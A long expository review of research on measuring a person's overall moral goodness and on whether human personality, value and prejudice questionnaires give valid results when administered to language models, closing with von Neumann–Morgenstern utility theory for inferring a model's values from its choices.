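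This is the most realistic of the proposals, because random errors in individual results tend to cancel out in a group's average. Consistent errors remain, so if the programme teaches pupils which answers their teachers like, the average will rise even if nobody has become more honest or kind.

*Assessing virtue* also objects that quantitative assessment on its own may favour programmes that indoctrinate pupils over those that educate them. One school might drill its pupils to hand back lost property without thinking, while another encourages them to think about what the owner has lost. The drilled pupils could well return more items. A researcher might test for the difference by letting pupils find a penknife belonging to a boy who has just threatened to hurt someone. A pupil who has only learned the rule will give it back, while one who understands the reason for the rule will take it to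 a teacher.

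## Can a person's overall goodness be put on one scale?

An employer, a voter or someone thinking of marriage may want to know whether a person is good on the whole. *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person’s Overall Moral Goodness* (Sun and Schwitzgebel, 2025) calls an instrument that could measure this a "moralometer" and argues that nobody is likely to build an accurate one. Jessie Sun is a psychologist who relies in her research on people's reports about their own and others' character. Eric Schwitzgebel is a philosopher who has long doubted such reports, so the two began the work partly as opponents. Schwitzgebel wrote in *The Conceptual and Methodological Challenges of Developing a Moralometer* (2025) that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever seriously tried to build a moralometer.

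### Fixed and flexible measures

A flexible measure lets the rater, who may be the person being rated or someone who knows them, decide what counts as moral. The simplest is a single question, "How moral are you?", with answers from 0 to 100. In a fixed measure, researchers choose the criteria and weights beforehand and apply them to everyone. They might average scores for compassion, honesty, fairness and loyalty. They might also combine records of charitable giving and meat purchases, in which case buying meat would lower a person's score even if they saw nothing wrong with eating it.

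*Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* explains that researchers who study moral behaviour must either decide which acts are moral matters or let participants decide. If researchers decide that driving to work is a moral matter, some participants will never have thought of it as one. Participants who decide for themselves can leave out embarrassing acts, and may have persuaded themselves that those acts don't count.

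### Whose standard?

Sun and Schwitzgebel set four requirements for a moralometer. The first is that there are general facts about how good people are. Moral skeptics deny that there are any moral facts, relativists think that what is right differs between groups, and particularists think it depends on details of each situation that no rule can list. Sun and Schwitzgebel set aside the extreme versions, on which even genocide would not be wrong everywhere, but take the moderate versions seriously. For example, whether a woman should give away a $100 windfall may depend on whether her children need dental work. A fixed measure would give her the same credit either way. A flexible measure, such as a neighbour's judgment, does better if the judge knows the circumstances and the local customs.

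The measure also has to count the right characteristics as good, which for a flexible measure means the judges have to be right about morality. People agree about a lot. When students at two American universities rated how relevant various traits are to morality, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.98. But campaigners for and against abortion may each consider themselves highly moral and the other side immoral. Adolf Eichmann apparently thought well of his fellow Nazis' characters, so a flexible measure would have given them high scores if he had been the judge.

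Researchers who prefer a fixed measure can take their criteria from common opinion or from an ethical theory. Common opinion once accepted slavery, and philosophers still disagree about which ethical theory is correct. On a strict utilitarian theory, which counts everyone's welfare equally, a rude man who saves lives by giving a tenth of his income to effective charities is better than a man who is very kind to his family but never gives. Many people would rank them the other way. Sun and Schwitzgebel see a major difficulty here for both kinds of measure, and makers of AI ethics benchmarks also have to choose a standard.

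### How much should each virtue count?

Even people who agree on a list of virtues may disagree about how to weigh them. Suppose Ana and Ben have these scores out of 10:

| | Honesty | Compassion | Average, equal weights | Average, compassion counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 4 | 6 | 5.33 |
| Ben | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.67 |

If honesty has a weight of 1 and compassion a weight of w, Ana's weighted total is 8 + 4w and Ben's is 5 + 6w. The totals are equal when w is 1.5. Ana's is higher when w is smaller than that, and Ben's is higher when w is larger.

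Giving traits equal weight still involves a choice, because the effect of the weights depends on the units. If the researchers had scored compassion out of 20, Ana would have 8 and Ben 12, and adding honesty would put Ben ahead by 17 to 16. Psychologists often divide each score by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the people in the sample differ, to deal with this. But then the order of Ana and Ben depends on who else took the test. If people in the sample differed half as much in compassion as in honesty, the division would double the weight of compassion relative to honesty and put Ben first.

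The researchers could not find out which weights are right by collecting more data about Ana and Ben. Philosophers call two goods incommensurable if there is no fact about how to weigh one against the other. Sun and Schwitzgebel ask whether someone who is stingy but fair is better than someone who is generous but plays favourites. Classical utilitarians measure all goods on one scale, the balance of pleasure over pain, but nobody can trace all the consequences of an act. In an episode of the television comedy *The Good Place*, a man loses moral points for giving his grandmother roses, because exploited workers picked them and the growers used toxic pesticides.

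Sun and Schwitzgebel hold the moderate view that there is often no single best weighting but rough comparisons are still possible. Stalin was clearly worse than Martin Luther King, even if Stalin had some virtues and King some vices. The same approach would let researchers rank some ordinary people. Suppose everyone agrees that compassion counts for at least half as much as honesty and at most twice as much. Either Ana or Ben could be ahead, depending on the weighting within that range, so researchers should leave them unranked. But they could rank Ana above Carl, who scores 3 on honesty and 5 on compassion, because he would overtake her only if compassion counted more than five times as much as honesty. This still assumes that the scores have equal units, which Michell would not accept.

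With a flexible measure, the judges supply the weights, usually without saying what they are. Landy found in *How do we decide if someone is a good or bad person?* that people's overall judgments looked like unweighted averages of what they knew about someone. Landy and Adriazola (2026) propose in *The what, how, and why of moral character judgments* that people average the information but give more weight to the bad, though they call the research behind this limited. A judge who does this might prefer Ben, because Ana's 4 for compassion is the lowest score either of them has. Such research can show which weights people use, but not whether they should use them.

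### A common cause or a sum

A trait such as anxiety is supposed to cause the things that indicate it. An anxious student sweats, sleeps badly and worries about exams, and if she becomes less anxious, all three should improve. By contrast, researchers usually calculate socioeconomic status from a person's income, education, wealth and job prestige. A pay rise increases a woman's status, but her status did not cause the pay rise, and her education stays the same. Psychologists call variables like anxiety reflective and variables like socioeconomic status formative.

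Sun and Schwitzgebel leave open whether overall goodness would be a single underlying disposition or only a sum of separate virtues, but the answer affects how researchers could choose the weight of each virtue. If one disposition makes people honest, compassionate and fair, these virtues should tend to occur together. Researchers could then estimate from the data which virtue best reflects the disposition and give it more weight. If goodness is only a sum, the virtues need not be correlated, and someone has to choose the weights on moral grounds because they are part of what "goodness" means.

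Even if Harman and Doris were right that most people lack global traits, one could still add up the good and harm a person had done. But the sum would explain very little. An employer who knows only that Ana's average is 6 cannot tell whether she is more likely to lie to a customer or to ignore a colleague in trouble. A sum also doesn't cause its parts, so it fits awkwardly with Borsboom's causal definition of validity, which Sun and Schwitzgebel adopt. Researchers would do better to apply that definition to honesty and compassion separately.

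There is some evidence that moral traits have common causes. In 2018 Moshagen and others proposed that psychopathy, sadism and similar traits share a core, a tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense. Sun and Schwitzgebel think it unclear whether this core can also explain exceptional goodness. Ratings of different virtues might also correlate just because the rater likes the person. Pringle, Sun and Carlson tried to address this in *What is the moral person like?*, using two samples totalling 458 people. They separated what self-ratings and informants' ratings have in common from what is particular to each, while allowing for a general tendency to rate positively. The common part is a better candidate for character than either rating alone, although a person and their informants could still share a mistake.

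### Does the score mean the same for everyone?

The last requirement is that a score has the same clear meaning whoever gives it and whoever receives it. Flexible measures do badly on this. Sun and Schwitzgebel imagine two judges comparing Abigail with Chien-Ho. One cares only about compassion and fairness and ranks Abigail higher, while the other also counts purity and respect for authority and ranks Chien-Ho higher. Yet the judges may agree completely about what each person is like. Researchers can ask judges to explain their ratings, but judges don't always know what influenced them. *Scrutinizing the Criteria for Character Strengths* points out that people are unlikely to share exactly the same idea of even a single trait such as kindness, which is one reason questionnaires ask about particular situations.

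Everyone can see what goes into a fixed measure, but the same act may not have the same moral importance for everyone. A $10 donation means more from a poor woman than from a rich one. A fixed standard may also be so far from ordinary morality that researchers can learn little from it about guilt, blame or admiration. A strict utilitarian might call people selfish for keeping both kidneys when a stranger needs one, but hardly anyone feels guilty about keeping both. Sun and Schwitzgebel conclude that purely flexible measures are untenable and that fixed ones are better but still face daunting problems.

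### Collecting the evidence

Even if researchers agreed on a standard, they would still need to find out how well each person meets it. People know their own motives and conduct best, but the wish to look good can distort what they report. In a study by Anglim and others, job applicants scored 0.50 standard deviations higher on sincerity, and 0.86 higher on fairness, than people who took the same questionnaire for research.

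Sun and Schwitzgebel also worry about "rating inversions", in which the better person gives herself the lower score. A man who knows little about sexism may think he is free of it, while a man who has thought about it notices traces in himself. In one study, prisoners rated themselves above the average member of the community on every prosocial trait except obeying the law. No one knows how common inversions are, but *Being good to look good* cites an analysis of 111 studies which found that people's reports of how much morality matters to their identity were only weakly related to their moral behaviour.

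The ideal informant knows a person well but doesn't particularly like her, and few people can provide one. On average, informants' reports are even more favourable than self-reports. Informants also see only part of a person's life, so Sun and Schwitzgebel recommend asking several, such as a friend, a partner and a colleague.

Some researchers have observed behaviour in daily life by giving people a device that records 30 seconds of sound about every ten minutes for a week or two. The recordings can show how often someone offers sympathy or belittles people, but a lie may sound like the truth. Motives also remain unclear. Researchers often treat people who keep money in an experiment, instead of donating it, as selfish, but 47% of online workers in one study gave financial need as their main reason for keeping a bonus. Some acts, such as giving a kidney to a stranger, reveal much more, but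 they are too rare to help rank most people.

Biological measures are harder to fake but much less informative. Scores based on many genes account for from 2% of the differences in self-reported callousness to 11% of those in self-reported empathy. These scores also stay the same even if a cruel person completely reforms.

### Why narrower traits fare better

Kant thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Most consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think one should lie. The two sides disagree about what a good person would do, but they can agree that the lie is dishonest. Sun and Schwitzgebel argue that this is why honesty is easier to measure than goodness. Measuring honesty also requires fewer weights. To score goodness by combining four virtues, each with four parts, researchers have to weigh the parts within each virtue and then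 the virtues against one another.

Measuring honesty alone raises some of the same problems. It isn't obvious how much telling the truth, keeping promises and not stealing should each count towards it. Standards of honesty also vary. In a well-known experiment on honesty in many countries, researchers handed in supposedly lost wallets and counted how often people emailed the owner. Critics replied that people in collectivist cultures may think it more honest to keep a wallet safe until the owner comes back for it.

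Philosophers disagree about well-being roughly as deeply as they do about morality, yet most scientists think they can measure well-being. Sun and Schwitzgebel point out that questionnaires based on rival theories of well-being tend to give similar results, perhaps because people both want and enjoy things like friendship and meaningful work. Moral theories may not converge in this way, since they can disagree about whether the rude donor is a better person than the kind man who never gives.

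Sun and Schwitzgebel therefore recommend more modest claims. Researchers could report an average of the virtues that North Americans considered important in 2023, and describe it that way instead of calling it "moral goodness". They could also study one kind of behaviour, such as whether philosophy students eat less meat after a class on the ethics of eating it. Some comparisons between groups may be reasonable if several kinds of evidence agree. Sun and Schwitzgebel strongly advise against using a moralometer to choose employees. One employer's unfair opinion of an applicant does limited harm if the next employer thinks better of her, but if every employer used the same instrument, its mistakes would count against the same people everywhere.

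### Can researchers describe virtue without settling ethics?

One reply to Sun and Schwitzgebel is that scientists can study what people are like and leave it to philosophers to decide what is good. Fowers and colleagues, whose STRIVE-4 model guides research on particular virtues, suggest that scientists could study a libertarian and a liberal conception of justice and test which better promotes cooperation or well-being. Libertarians emphasise property rights and voluntary agreements, while many liberals also want fairer shares for the poor. A man who never breaks a contract but opposes all taxes for welfare might score high on a libertarian scale of justice and low on a liberal one. Both scores could be accurate, and a researcher could calculate them without deciding which conception is right.

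Researchers can use this approach to report how each conception of justice relates to other things, but not to decide which conception is better. If people with libertarian views of justice cooperated more, this would count in favour of those views only for someone who already valued cooperation in that setting. Cooperation can be harmful, as when companies secretly fix prices. If liberal views made people happier, a libertarian could answer that justice protects people's rights even when violating them would increase happiness.

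Fowers, Cokelet and Leonhardt (2024) do not claim that virtue research is neutral. In another chapter of their book, they reject a strict division between facts and values, arguing that science itself depends on values because it aims at goods such as knowledge and human welfare. In the concluding chapter, *Virtue Science and Psychology*, they add that the success of virtue science gives further reason to doubt the division. Sun and Schwitzgebel also think that moral psychology inevitably involves values, and ask researchers to state theirs openly.

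Science depends on values, but those values don't settle the disputes that a moralometer would have to settle. Two scientists, one libertarian and one liberal, can both value knowledge, report their results honestly and want people to live well, and still disagree about taxes. Success in predicting behaviour wouldn't settle such disputes either, since a good measure of ruthlessness might predict behaviour as well as a good measure of kindness.

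Values also affect how researchers name their scales. A researcher who calls the libertarian scale "justice", without qualification, takes a side on what justice is, and can avoid doing so by calling it "respect for property and contracts". Two researchers who disagree about how much compassion matters could still agree on all four of Ana's and Ben's scores, provided they agreed on what counts as honest and compassionate. They could publish those scores together and let readers apply their own weights, but they would have to settle their moral disagreement before publishing a single ranking of Ana and Ben by goodness.

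## Do human personality and value questionnaires work on language models?

Separate scores for honesty and compassion let readers apply their own weights, but only if each score describes the test-taker. Language models will answer almost any questionnaire written for people, and researchers have given them tests of personality, values, political opinions and willingness to take risks. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Psychometrics* that the answers might be informative because training texts carry traces of their writers' personalities, values and prejudices. A model may therefore pick up traits, "metaphorically speaking", that affect what it writes, and a questionnaire might detect them.

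### One model playing 1,250 people

The most detailed evidence in favour comes from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They used two questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items, to test 18 models on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel bad).

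Psychologists validate a questionnaire by giving it to many people who differ. To get similar data from a single model, the researchers put one of 50 short biographies before each item and told the model to answer as that person, who might work in an animal shelter or blog about saltwater aquariums. They combined the biographies with five versions of the instructions and five of the answer options to get 1,250 simulated respondents per model.

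The larger models trained to follow instructions did well. The researchers measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is based on how well the items agree and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4o's alpha was at least 0.95 for every trait, while that of Llama 2 70B, which lacks that training, was never above 0.07. GPT-4o's scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average, compared with about 0.42 for different traits. Simulated people who scored high on agreeableness also scored low on aggression, as real people do.

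Serapio-García and his colleagues then tested whether the questionnaire scores predicted behaviour. They added adjectives to the biographies, such as "extremely talkative" or "a bit timid", and had four of the models write social media posts as these characters. A separate program rated the personality expressed in the posts. Its ratings correlated with the characters' questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. The journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, concludes that the measurements are reliable and valid for some models "under specific prompting configurations". Some later research on AI safety, including *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025), takes the validity of such measurements as established.

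These results show that a capable model can play a character consistently. But the same description shaped both the questionnaire answers and the posts, so we would expect them to agree. An actor playing a miser could answer a questionnaire about generosity in character, and his answers would predict his improvised lines well, but we still wouldn't know whether he was generous himself. Serapio-García and his colleagues reasonably call what they measured "synthetic" personality. A developer usually also wants to know what the model is like when nobody has assigned it a character.

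### Separating the trait from the bias

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) asked whether models differ in personality or only in response bias. They left out the biographies and treated each model as one respondent. They gave the 300-item questionnaire to 56 models, one item per chat, and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people.

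Someone who answers 4 out of 5 to "I keep my promises" may be describing her conduct, or she may answer 4 to everything. Psychologists tell the two apart with reverse-keyed items, for which agreement indicates less of the trait. For example, she should disagree with "I often break my promises" if she is answering honestly, but will agree with it if she has a bias towards 4.

Meyer and colleagues express this in an equation:

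answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The respondent's trait is θ and her bias is b. The key, k, is +1 for ordinary (forward) items and −1 for reversed ones, so the trait pushes the answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them in the same direction. Over many items the noise largely averages out. If F is a respondent's average answer to forward items and R is her average answer to reversed ones, then:

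F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Solving for the trait and the bias gives:

θ = m + (F − R) / 2

b = (F + R) / 2 − m

If a model answers 4 to everything, F and R are both 4, so its trait is 3 + 0 = 3, the midpoint, and its bias is 4 − 3 = 1. Its answers contain no information about honesty. Yet it would score 4 out of 5 and look honest on a questionnaire with only forward items, and it would look dishonest on one with only reversed items, where the scoring rule turns each 4 into a 2. A woman who averages 4 on forward items and 2 on reversed ones has a trait of 4 and no bias.

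The equation also shows whether a group of respondents differ mainly in trait or in bias. Covariance is positive when two numbers tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The term 2m is the same for everyone, so it doesn't affect the covariance of F and R:

Cov(F, R) = Cov(b + θ, b − θ) = Var(b) − Var(θ)

The terms that combine b with θ cancel. Three people who differ only in honesty might average 4, 3 and 2 on the forward items and 2, 3 and 4 on the reversed ones, so F and R correlate at −1. Three models that differ only in bias might average 4, 3 and 2 on both, so the correlation is +1.

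Among the 20,993 people, the correlation ranged from −0.69 for agreeableness to −0.82 for neuroticism. Among the 56 models, it ranged from +0.61 for agreeableness to +0.81 for extraversion. Excluding the five models that gave the same answer to all 300 items lowered the correlations only to between +0.55 and +0.74.

If trait and bias are unrelated, bias's share of the variation is (1 + r) / 2, where r is the correlation between F and R. By this formula, bias accounts for 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of the differences between people. These percentages are calculated from the correlations, so they shouldn't count as extra evidence.

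They also describe differences between models, not the level of a trait in any one of them. If every developer had trained its models to the same high level of agreeableness, bias would account for most of the remaining variation in their answers. The estimates don't fit this explanation well, because the models cluster near the midpoint of each trait. Either way, a personality ranking of these models based on their raw answers would mostly reflect bias.

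### How bias produces high reliability

Meyer and colleagues extended the analysis to 29 instruments, meaning scales or tasks that each measure one trait. Five were the Big Five scales, and 24 measured willingness to take risks, some through tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Researchers can build the equivalent of reverse keying into these tasks by making the risky lottery option A in some problems and option B in others. They can then distinguish a respondent who likes risk, and so switches letters, from one who just prefers B.

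Bias raises the correlation between items scored in the same direction and lowers it between items scored in opposite directions. If a group of models differ only in bias and answer four forward items, a model that gives a high answer to one gives a high answer to all, so every pair of items correlates perfectly. If two of the items are reversed, then after scoring, the two forward items still correlate perfectly with each other, as do the two reversed ones, but the other four of the six pairs have a correlation of −1. The average correlation falls from 1 to −0.33. As a balanced questionnaire gets longer, the average approaches zero.

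The models' answers followed this pattern closely. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reversed items had a correlation of −0.95 with the average correlation between items. On instruments with few or no reversed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61. A ten-item questionnaire with that average has an alpha of 0.94, which most psychologists would consider excellent. On balanced instruments the average fell to about zero, and on one task alpha was −0.52. The relationship was much weaker in people, at −0.41, and their answers to different items still agreed on balanced instruments.

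Trouble with words like "not", which many reversed items contain, probably doesn't explain the correlations in the personality analysis. The researchers repeated the analysis without those items and got nearly the same correlations. The pattern on the 29 instruments persisted when they showed the models earlier items, reversed the order of the answer options, or read the models' probabilities for each answer instead of their text.

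They don't know what causes the bias. It is fairly stable within a model, at least on instruments of the same type, so it isn't just noise. Some models lean towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, which counts against the explanation that developers trained models to please users. Socially desirable answering wouldn't explain it either, since a model that claimed every good quality would agree with forward items about agreeableness and disagree with reversed ones.

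This helps explain why Serapio-García and his colleagues reached such a different conclusion with the same 300 items. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reversed, so response bias alone would have produced an alpha near zero. GPT-4o's alpha of 0.95 must have come largely from the content of the items, because the answers changed with the instructions and the character. The two studies are compatible if capable models can answer consistently as many different people, but the answers they give without a biography are a poor measure of how one model's personality differs from another's.

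### Larger and newer models

The study found little evidence that bias is limited to small models. Its 46 open models, which anyone can download, have between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The larger ones were slightly less biased, but the correlation between size and the amount of bias was only −0.14 to −0.25, depending on the trait, and was never statistically significant.

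The other ten models were proprietary: three versions of Anthropic's Claude, three of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, two of Alibaba's Qwen, one Google Gemini and xAI's Grok 4.2. They were less biased than the open models, and the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias was about the same as the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, about twice as large for openness and extraversion, and in between for neuroticism.

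Meyer and colleagues also compared the models with an "average human", and by this standard even the proprietary models were clearly more biased than people. They prefer this comparison because averaging removes the noise in individual answers. But averaging also cancels real biases, since some people agree too readily and others disagree too readily. Comparing the models with individual people therefore seems fairer, and it makes the best models look better than the paper's title suggests.

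Still, the profiles of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 changed noticeably depending on whether the researchers scored the forward or the reversed items. Bias was also larger on the risk instruments than on the personality questionnaire, perhaps because the training text contains more about personality tests. This matters for safety because a developer is more likely to worry about a model's willingness to take risks than its extraversion.

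The researchers collected the proprietary models' answers in April and May 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. The proprietary models' lower bias gives some reason to expect less bias in their successors, but this is a guess until someone tests them. Ten models are also too few to establish whether the strongest models differ from one another mainly in trait or in bias. The researchers gave the proprietary models the risk instruments only with step-by-step reasoning turned off, so how they would answer after reasoning is unknown.

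### Whether the five traits appear in models

Even if response bias were removed, "extraversion" might not mean the same thing in a model as in a person. When psychologists use a test on a new group of people, they check for measurement invariance, which means that respondents with the same level of the trait are equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to. Without it, a 4 from a model and a 4 from a person can't be compared.

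In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) looked for this in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They first measured how much each model tended to agree with items regardless of their content, using an index equal to twice the bias in Meyer's equation. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of a sample of about a million people. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each scored 1.5.

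They then had each model answer a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as 100 different characters and used factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose answers vary together. In people, the items form five groups that match the five traits, and answers to reversed items vary in the opposite direction to answers to forward ones. No model's answers formed these groups, and only GPT-4's showed some separation between forward and reversed items.

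The researchers also tested how well the answers fitted models of personality specified in advance by psychologists. They used a common index on which 1 is a perfect fit and psychologists usually require at least 0.95. When the researchers treated each trait as a single scale, GPT-4's answers fitted about as well as people's, at 0.78 against 0.79. When they divided each trait into its three recognised parts, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy for extraversion, the fit rose to 0.90 for people but fell to 0.55 for GPT-4. Llama 2's answers fitted poorly, yet its alpha reached 0.94, above the 0.87 for people. Sühr and colleagues concluded that alpha means little until researchers have shown that the items measure what the scoring assumes.

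Serapio-García and his colleagues found a more human pattern in their strongest models. In an exploratory analysis, over 72% of GPT-4o's items grouped with the expected trait, compared with less than 45% for Llama 2-Chat 7B. They treated this result with caution because responses generated from 50 biographies with varied instructions don't differ as the responses of 1,250 people do. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the longer questionnaire or the choice of models might explain the disagreement.

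Both studies depend on an unsettled question about what counts as an individual. If GPT-4 is one respondent, its 100 characters are 100 performances, and nobody would look for the structure of human personality in a single actor's performances. If GPT-4 is a population, its members are whatever characters the researcher thought to describe. Meyer and colleagues avoid inventing characters by comparing models with one another, but they have only 56 respondents, several of them from the same model families.

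### Comparing answers with conduct

A questionnaire could have an unfamiliar structure and still be useful if it predicted what a model does. In October 2025, Jung, Lutz and colleagues tested whether questionnaires predict behaviour in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, using 17 models and established questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality. They gave the models no characters to play, and paired each questionnaire with a task that users might give a model.

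For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted words associated with gender stereotypes. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to people moving to a large American city, and the researchers compared the advice given to white and Black users with otherwise identical profiles. For morality, the models gave advice on dilemmas, such as whether to stand up to someone in authority, and GPT-4o judged which values the advice supported.

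Rewording the items changed most models' answers no more than it changed people's. Reversing the order of the answer options changed the models' answers much more. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the items on the sexism questionnaire after the reversal.

Scores on the different questionnaires correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores, for example, tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). But the scores did not predict how models behaved in the tasks. The correlations were weak or negative, and those for sexism and racism were negative, so models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaires tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled women's reference letters with words about warmth and generosity, which can hurt women applying for management jobs.

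Developers train models to reject openly prejudiced statements, and Jung and colleagues suggest that this training may affect models' answers to "Women are too easily offended" without affecting the reference letters they write. That would also explain why scores on the sexism and racism questionnaires agree. Both could be measuring how firmly a model rejects obvious prejudice, which is a real tendency but much narrower than sexism or racism.

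The negative correlations are less certain than the lack of positive ones. Each correlation rests on only 16 models, because the researchers had to leave one out of this part of the study, and they compared each questionnaire with only one task. One can also question the tasks, since calling a woman warm isn't always sexist. But a developer who had relied on the questionnaire would have had no warning about the letters. Jung and colleagues also cite several other studies in which models' descriptions of themselves didn't match their behaviour.

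This seems to contradict the correlation of 0.67 that Serapio-García and his colleagues found between questionnaire scores and social media posts, but they put a description of the trait into every prompt. Jung and colleagues did not, and without a shared description, the models' answers did not match their conduct.

### Questionnaires based on real requests

Ordinary questionnaires may fail because answering their items is so unlike what models normally do. *Established Psychometric vs. Ecologically Valid Questionnaires* (Choi, Song et al., 2025) compares standard personality and value questionnaires with the Value Portrait, which uses real requests for advice. In one item, someone asks about wedding etiquette because her fiancé's father may die close to the date, and a suggested response is to cancel the wedding for now. The model rates how similar the response is to its own thoughts, and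 a high rating counts towards its scores for conformity and conscientiousness.

The two kinds of questionnaire gave quite different profiles for the ten models. Scores on the longer of two values questionnaires differed from Value Portrait scores by an average of 0.74 points on a six-point scale. The ranking of a model's personality traits often changed too. The ranking of its values was more stable in most models, largely because benevolence and concern for all people were near the top on both kinds of questionnaire. Choi and colleagues suspect that developers' training has strengthened these two values. If so, their scores would be the most likely to reflect something real in the models.

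When Choi and colleagues asked models which value each item measured, the models were right 89% of the time on the standard questionnaire and 20% of the time on the Value Portrait. Their answers to items measuring the same value were also more consistent on the standard questionnaire. The researchers infer that this consistency may come from recognising the value and giving the expected answer. The pattern doesn't prove this, because clearer items should improve both recognition and consistency in any respondent.

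A test with famous characters further supports the suspicion. The researchers told the models to answer as heroes, such as Harry Potter and Gandhi, or villains, such as Voldemort and Hitler. On the standard questionnaires, the villains scored higher on power and the heroes scored higher on helping others. On the Value Portrait, the heroes scored higher on everything, including power and neuroticism. Characters of different ages also differed far more on the standard values questionnaire than real people do. The average gap between characters aged 20–39 and those over 80 was 1.31 points, compared with 0.59 on the Value Portrait and 0.50 among Europeans in a large survey.

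The Value Portrait also has weaknesses. It links a response to a trait or value if 46 people's ratings of that response correlated with their scores on short standard questionnaires. With 520 responses, 15 traits and values and so few people, some of these links must be due to chance. The models also still only rate advice that someone else wrote. When the two instruments disagree, at least one mismeasures the model, but researchers would have to look at the advice the model gives to find out which.

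### Would better questionnaires solve the problem?

Most of these critics think researchers should build better instruments. Some improvements are easy, such as balancing forward and reversed items, or estimating the bias and subtracting it. Meyer and colleagues suggest that reversing the answer scale for half the items might even be enough, though nobody has tested this. Models don't get tired, so a questionnaire for them can also be much longer than one for people.

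Older questionnaires may also contain useful safeguards. *MindShift* (2025) tested models with the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long clinical questionnaire with built-in checks for careless or inconsistent answers. The checks flagged some models' answers as untrustworthy, which allows researchers to discard bad data. When the researchers added instructions meant to raise or lower a score, large models' scores moved in the intended direction at least 95% of the time. This result has the same limitation as the simulated biographies, because it shows that a model can follow an instruction about a trait, not that its ordinary answers reflect one.

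Balancing a questionnaire can remove a false signal, but it doesn't ensure that the answers measure a trait. Meyer and colleagues found that, on balanced instruments, models' answers to different items about the same trait hardly agreed. Perhaps models have no stable traits of this kind. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* takes roughly this view and attributes to models only "personality expression", meaning regularities in what they write that depend on their training and the prompt. But the items may also be unsuitable for models, since many assume a body and a social life, as "I like to go to parties" does. Similarly, a questionnaire about driving wouldn't tell us much about the patience of people who have never driven, and we couldn't conclude from their answers that they have no patience.

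A questionnaire about things that models do would be a fairer test. To measure honesty, it could ask whether the model reports failed steps in a task, admits that it doesn't know something, or corrects a user who is pleased with a wrong answer. Half the items would describe the opposite behavior. Researchers could then count how often the model does each of these things and see whether its answers predict the counts. Some researchers skip self-description and try to infer a model's values from its choices between outcomes.

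A questionnaire that predicted the recorded behavior of existing models would save work only if it also predicted the behavior of models nobody had observed yet. Psychologists can validate a test on a few thousand people and then use it on others, because people resemble one another and change slowly. A single round of training can change a model's behavior and its answers separately, so a questionnaire that worked on one version may fail on the next. Until researchers find a questionnaire that keeps working across versions, a developer who wants to know whether a model writes biased reference letters should ask it for some and check them for bias.

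## Can a model's choices be turned into a scale of its values?

Researchers can infer what a model values by offering it pairs of outcomes and seeing which it picks, rather than asking it to describe itself. Economists have long studied people this way. One choice shows only which of two things someone prefers, but in the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that choices between risky options can also show by how much, provided the chooser's preferences meet four conditions.

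### From choices to utilities

Suppose a researcher offers Ana lotteries with known probabilities of winning a bicycle, a weekend by the sea or nothing. Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she prefers the bicycle to the weekend and the weekend to nothing, she prefers the bicycle to nothing. Continuity requires that, with those preferences, some chance of the bicycle, with nothing otherwise, is exactly as good to her as the weekend for certain. Independence requires that if she prefers the bicycle to the weekend, she also prefers a 10% chance of the bicycle to a 10% chance of the weekend, as long as the other 90% brings the same result in both cases.

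If Ana meets all four conditions, each prize has a utility u, and she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

U(lottery) = p₁ × u(prize 1) + p₂ × u(prize 2) + …

The researcher can set the utility of nothing at 0 and of the bicycle at 1. If Ana is indifferent between the weekend for certain and a 70% chance of the bicycle, the utility of the weekend is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The researcher can then predict Ana's other choices, and the predictions could turn out wrong. For example, she should prefer a 60% chance of the weekend (0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42) to a 40% chance of the bicycle (0.40).

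The researcher chose the 0 and the 1. If he had set nothing at 20 and the bicycle at 70, the weekend would be at 55. The step from nothing to the weekend would still be 7/3 times the step from the weekend to the bicycle, but the weekend would no longer have 70% of the bicycle's utility. Utility is therefore measured on an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius.

The scale also applies to only one chooser at a time. If Ben's utility for the weekend is 0.7 too, this doesn't show that he wants it as much as Ana does, because the researcher set the bicycle at 1 for both of them. Ben may be desperate for either prize while Ana hardly cares. For the same reason, equal utilities don't show that two language models value an outcome equally strongly.

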